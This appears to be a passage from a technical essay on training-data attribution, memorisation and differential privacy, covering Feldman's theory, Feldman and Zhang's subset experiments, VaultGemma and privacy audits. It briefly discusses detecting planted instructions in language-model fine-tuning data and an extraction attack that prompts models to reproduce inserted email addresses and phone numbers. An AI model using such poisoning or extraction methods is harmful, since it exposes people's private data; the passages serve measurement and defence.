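Searching over thresholds makes small effects look larger than they are. Suppose the target has no effect, and each set contains 100 independent measurements. At a threshold that 5% of them exceed, the estimated μ has a standard deviation of about 0.30 around zero, so its average size is 0.24. The largest value over all thresholds must on average be at least that large. Measurements from neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, which reduces the effective sample size and increases the bias. An auditor avoids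 this bias by choosing the threshold on some of the data and measuring the rates on the rest.

The conversion formula also becomes infinite when either error rate is zero, which usually happens at the most extreme thresholds. A program has to keep the rates above zero or skip those thresholds, and the highest scores may depend on how it does so.

This matters for the case that Panda and colleagues use to explain why f-INE outperforms LESS. A planted instruction asked for a story about Biden's childhood, and the answer contained only faint criticism. f-INE gave it a score of 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, while LESS gave it 0.04. The average similarities with and without the instruction were close, but the measurements without it had a long tail of high values that was absent from the measurements with it. Panda and colleagues take this as evidence that f-INE detects a subtle effect that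 an average misses. They may be right, but the score depends on a few of the 100 checkpoints, in a region where one of the estimated rates is zero. In the algorithm as written, the measurements without the instruction also come entirely from other examples, so their tail may partly reflect which examples happened to be in those batches.

The experiments show that f-INE can find mislabelled images and planted instructions, which is useful for cleaning data. They do not test whether it predicts the effect of removing those examples. Testing this would require deleting the highest-ranked instructions, fine-tuning again with many seeds, and comparing the resulting models' answers with those of models fine-tuned after deleting the same number of randomly chosen instructions.

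## Explaining model behaviour through memorised and rare examples

Suppose a language model completes a sentence with someone's phone number, and an engineer finds one training document that contains the number. If that document explains the output, a model trained without it would probably have written something else. A differential privacy guarantee can contradict this explanation because it limits how much removing one training example can change the probability of an output.

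### When privacy rules out an explanation

Over many training runs, the model produces the output with probability b if the document is in the training data and probability a if it is not. The ratio (b − a)/b is the excess share, the fraction of the output's occurrences in runs with the document that exceeds what would be expected without it. Epidemiologists use the same ratio to estimate what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking.

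Private training guarantees that b ≤ e^ε·a + δ, so the excess share is at most 1 − e^{−ε}, plus a term that matters only for outputs whose probability is not much larger than δ. If k examples are removed together, ε becomes kε.

| ε for one example | Largest excess share, one example | Ten examples | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
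| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 0.1, if a model trained with the document has a 1% chance of producing the number, a model trained without it has at least a 0.9% chance, so the document can't be the main reason for the output. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, so the engineer may be right that the document is the main reason.

While the limit on a group's effect is small, it grows almost in proportion to the size of the group. Even a strong guarantee for single examples therefore allows a model's behaviour to be explained by a large group of them. For example, thousands of web pages mention the capital of France, so removing one would not change whether a model knows it, but removing all of them might.

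Differential privacy also does not rule out explanations of a single training run, because its guarantee covers only averages over the randomness of training, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Checking such an explanation would require repeating the run with the same noise, and anyone who knows the noise can subtract it.

### Why accurate learning can require memorisation

Strong privacy rules out single-example explanations. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that it must also reduce accuracy when the data contain many rare subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, include common species in ordinary poses and a long tail of unusual species, angles and backgrounds. In his model, a learner can't reliably label a subgroup before seeing an example from it.

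Many subgroups in a long tail appear in the training data exactly once. Some of these single examples come from subgroups with a frequency of around 1/n, which will probably turn up again in new data. Others come from subgroups so rare that they hardly affect accuracy on new data. One example isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, so a learner has to memorise both to benefit from the first.

Feldman proved that an algorithm's expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least τ₁ for every single example it gets wrong, where

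τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^{n−1}] / E[α(1 − α)^{n−1}]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The formula gives the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once in n examples.

Suppose we draw 1,000 photographs from a population with 300 subgroups that each make up 1 in 1,000 photographs, 10,000 subgroups that each make up 1 in 100,000, and some common subgroups. On average, about 110 of the 300 subgroups and 99 of the 10,000 appear exactly once. A model that gets all 209 of those photographs wrong also gets their subgroups wrong in new data, which adds 11.1 percentage points to its error. The 99 rarest subgroups account for only 0.1 points. Memorising their photographs barely reduces the error, but the learner cannot distinguish them from the other 110.

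Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subgroups and n = 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subgroup, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, failing to fit all of these single examples adds about 7 percentage points to an optimal error of about 15%.

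The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. If a label is more likely right than wrong and the rest of the data gives no evidence about it, the best policy is to fit it. In a common subgroup, other examples reveal a wrong label, so memorising it is unnecessary and can do harm.

Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. If all ten labels are equally likely when the example is left out of training, a private algorithm trained with the example predicts its label correctly with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ, which is about 27% at ε = 1 when δ is negligible. In the Zipf example, such an algorithm loses at least 6 percentage points of accuracy. Above about ε = 2.3, the bound on the probability exceeds 100% and no longer limits memorisation. Feldman notes that an algorithm which fits every training label has no useful uniform stability bound, although it can still be stable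 for the average example.

### Training on thousands of random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for these effects in real networks. Measuring every memorisation score directly would require retraining many times without each example, or about five million runs for 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1. They found a much cheaper way:

1. Train thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data.
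2. For each training example, compare how often models label it correctly when their subset includes it and when it doesn't. The difference estimates its memorisation score.
3. Make the same comparison for each test example. The difference estimates the training example's influence on it.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on the MNIST digits, 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on the much larger ImageNet. Every model trained on a dataset contributes to the score of every example in it. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 were trained on a given example and 1,200 were not, so the standard error of its score is at most 0.017.

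On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the high-scoring group includes many mislabelled and ambiguous images, so one might have expected its removal to reduce accuracy less than removing random examples. Memorisation mattered far less on MNIST, where the images are much more alike.

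To test whether single training examples could explain individual predictions, Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a memorised training example and a test example of the same class. In each pair, including the training example had to raise the probability of classifying the test example correctly by at least 0.15. They found 35 pairs on MNIST, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked very similar.

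They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained 100 new models. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The removed images had therefore improved accuracy on similar test images and on little else, as Feldman's argument predicts. Private training with ε below 0.3 would rule out every such pair, because no single example could change any probability by 0.15.

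### How far the evidence goes

Some of the pairs reflect how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates, of which CIFAR-100 has many, or photographs from the same series. A model that benefits from memorising these hasn't necessarily learned anything about a rare subgroup. However, more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those did not come from the same series.

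Training on 70% subsets also changes what the score measures. Suppose an unusual photograph has one close lookalike in the training set. Removing the photograph from the full dataset changes little, because the lookalike remains. But 30% of the random subsets lack the lookalike, so the photograph's score is about 0.3. The 32% figure may therefore include examples that would not count as memorised if the model were trained on all the data. Training on subsets can also reveal influence that two similar examples share, which removing one example at a time from the full dataset would miss.

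Feldman and Zhang also tried to speed up the experiment by training one network on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its internal representation of each image and retraining only the last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The faster method failed because most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers.

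*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks and measured memorisation with influence functions. This method avoids retraining but can miss memorised examples that the network fits almost perfectly.

The theory assumes that the learner can't work out the label any other way. In the example with 1,000 photographs, a learner that could label unseen subgroups correctly 80% of the time would lose only 2.2 percentage points by not memorising, instead of 11.1. Pretraining on other data may give a learner this ability. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later theoretical work also finds memorising single examples necessary, but it is unclear whether these results carry over to more typical datasets.

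In 2017, Arpit and colleagues showed that some training techniques make networks worse at fitting random labels without making them much less accurate on real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't need memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks were still memorising, because they fit their real training labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% accuracy on test data.

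The benefit may extend beyond a subgroup's own members. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorising rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them. But a high memorisation score doesn't show that an example is useful. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that mislabelled examples and helpful rare ones both have large self-influence. Telling them apart requires looking at their influence on test examples.

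### How privacy affects rare groups

A differentially private model should lose the most accuracy on subgroups with the fewest training examples. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 1, its accuracy in fitting a subgroup is at most 27% if the subgroup appears once in the training data and at most 74% if it appears twice. The limit disappears at three examples, or at 24 if ε = 0.1.

Feldman's theory offers an explanation for two earlier experimental findings. Feldman cites a 2019 comparison by Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, in which the images that private models got wrong and ordinary models got right were outliers or atypical members of their class. In the same year, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported that private training reduces accuracy more for groups with less data.

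The average accuracy of a private model can also be misleading. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues reported 98% accuracy on MNIST with private training and 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. Even when the overall loss is small, the loss for a small group can be large, so anyone evaluating a private model should measure accuracy separately for rare groups.

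### VaultGemma and the cost in facts

*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, Google, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start on the same data mixture as Google's Gemma 2 models. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). A long document can fill several sequences. The data mixture could also include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. By the standard rule for groups, seven copies of a sequence have ε = 14, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 1.2 million.

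The published training settings imply a much tighter limit for ordinary outputs. If the mixture contained 13 trillion tokens after sampling, it had about 12.7 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 of them, so a given sequence had a chance p of 0.000041 of being in each batch. With the noise multiplier of 0.614, the formula for DP-SGD gives

μ² = 100,000 × p² × (e^{2.65} − 1) ≈ 0.0022.

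This is also roughly the variance of the overall probability ratio. The probability of any event can change by at most half the square root of this variance, or 0.023, and this bound does not rely on the normal approximation.

One sequence can raise the chance of an output by at most about 2.3 percentage points, and seven copies can raise it by at most 16. Raising the chance from 25% to 75% would take at least 22 sequences. The published ε gives a looser limit because it has to cover extremely unlikely draws of the noise, with odds of about one in ten billion. It still gives the better limit for rare strings such as passwords, because one sequence can multiply their probability by at most about 7.4.

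To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or with small differences. They detected no memorisation in this model, but did detect it in every non-private Gemma model. For text that appears only once, the guarantee already predicts this result, so the test is more informative about repeated text. A million samples can't rule out memorisation. If they were drawn uniformly from the training sequences, up to three sequences in a million could still be memorised, or about 38,000 in all.

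The loss of accuracy is large, particularly for facts. These are the published scores in per cent:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, plausible continuations | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

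VaultGemma and Gemma 3 differ in more than privacy, since Gemma 3 is a newer design. The pattern still fits Feldman's argument, because TriviaQA requires specific facts, many of which probably appear in few documents. The other three tests are multiple choice, so guessing alone earns a quarter to a third of the points.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. For science articles created after 2020, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model twice as large but trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2, released before those articles existed, reached 39.1%. VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles, but its claims on these topics were only roughly as accurate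 as those of a model that had never seen them.

They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts that appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. These thresholds are probably too high for large datasets, because each pass contained only about 580 sentences. The same ε requires less noise relative to the signal when each batch is larger, and VaultGemma learned some trivia at ε = 2.

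When a model trained with differential privacy hasn't learned a fact, it often writes something false instead of leaving the fact out. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Such an error can't be traced to any single document, but the noise added during training might explain it.

### Repeated secrets

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a secret has to appear in the training data before a model reproduces it. They added 800 secrets, all email addresses and phone numbers, to the fine-tuning data of four small language models, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. An attacker then prompted each model with the text that came just before a secret and checked whether the output contained it.

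The table shows the smallest number of copies tested at which the attacker recovered at least half the secrets. A dash means the attacker recovered fewer than half at every number tested, up to 50.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipped gradients, no noise | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | – |
| VaultGemma-1B | – | – | – |

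With DP-SGD, the attacker recovered no secrets, even those with 50 copies. The formal guarantee doesn't explain this, because ε = 250 for 50 copies, which is too large to rule out recovery. The noise evidently protected repeated secrets much better than the worst-case analysis guarantees, at least against these attacks. However, only 80 secrets appeared 50 times, so recovering none of them is consistent with a true recovery rate of up to about 4%.

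Scores that showed whether a secret had been in the training data did not reliably identify which secrets the attacker could recover. An example can leave a detectable trace even if the model never repeats it. Hu (2026), in *Advancing Generative AI via the Science of Data*, reports that models with the same formal privacy guarantee (ε) can differ markedly in how much they reveal in practice, partly because of their training settings.

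### Why exposure is relative

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack and retrained the model. Other examples that had been safe then became vulnerable to the same attack, so whether a model memorises an example depends on the other examples in the training data.

If a training set contains two similar, unusual photographs, removing either one changes little, because the model can label it from the other. Both therefore have memorisation scores near 0. If someone deletes the first, the model has to memorise the second, and its score may rise to nearly 1. Carlini and colleagues warn that deleting one person's data on request could therefore harm the privacy of others.

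The same effect can mislead someone looking for an explanation. If either photograph alone is enough for the model to recognise a third, removing only one has almost no effect. Neither would appear to matter in a ranking by removal effects, even though removing both would change the prediction. Before concluding that no example was responsible, one should group close lookalikes and remove each group together. Removing a random group of the same size provides a useful comparison, as it did for Feldman and Zhang.

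### Influence in language models

For text, researchers have replaced the memorisation score with counterfactual memorisation, which *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes as an extension of the score to data without labels. It compares how well models predict a passage they were trained on with how well other models predict it without having trained on it. Training enough large language models for this comparison is usually too expensive, so most work on these models relies on influence functions.

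Grosse, Bae and colleagues found in 2023 that the influence of training sequences on a language model's output is heavy-tailed. A small fraction of the sequences accounts for much of the total influence, but any one sequence contributes only a little. They concluded that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of sequences.

A simple calculation shows that these findings are compatible. Suppose there are a million training sequences, and the influence of the r-th most influential one is proportional to 1/r. The top 1% then carries 68% of the total influence, but the top sequence carries only 7%. A user shown the top three sequences would see the sources of only 13% of the influence, and might easily take them for a full explanation.

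Explaining a behaviour by a group of examples is more promising. In the f-INE experiment, 50 planted instructions together changed a model's answers. But confirming that a group of documents caused a behaviour still requires training a model without them, perhaps a smaller one.

### Leaks and manipulation

Attackers can also use explanations of a model's predictions to infer which records were in its training data, as Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed in 2021. The privacy risk is most direct when the explanation consists of training examples. In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, 1,298 test images each depended strongly on a single training image, so explaining one of those predictions by example would mean showing the user that training image. Explanations of this kind would often reveal the records of unusual people.

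Training the model privately doesn't solve this, because the explanation uses the original data again. An explanation that names training examples can't be private either. Suppose a system always answers with a training example. It returns a record that isn't in the data with probability 0, so the privacy inequality limits the probability of returning that record when it is in the data to e^ε × 0 + δ = δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the probability that an answer shows any given record is at most 1 in 100,000, however large ε is.

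A private explanation can still describe groups, for example with a noisy count of how many influential documents came from each source. These counts use up privacy budget, and the noise mostly hides a source that contributed only one or two documents. People who already have access to the data, such as internal auditors, can still get exact explanations.

People also have a reason to manipulate attribution scores, especially if the scores determine payments. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without exchanging their data. A server scores each participant by how much their updates improve the model. The researchers found that one participant could greatly raise its score by adding a small amount of artificial data, chosen to suit what such scores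 reward. This did not reduce the model's accuracy, and defences that look for unusual updates did not detect it. Most honest participants received a smaller share of the credit.

The effect of removing an example can understate its value when the training set contains a copy. If a hospital contributes the only example of a rare disease, removing it may greatly reduce accuracy. If another participant then submits a copy, removing either one alone has almost no effect, so the hospital's contribution appears worthless. Scoring similar examples as a group captures their combined value, but does not identify who supplied the original.
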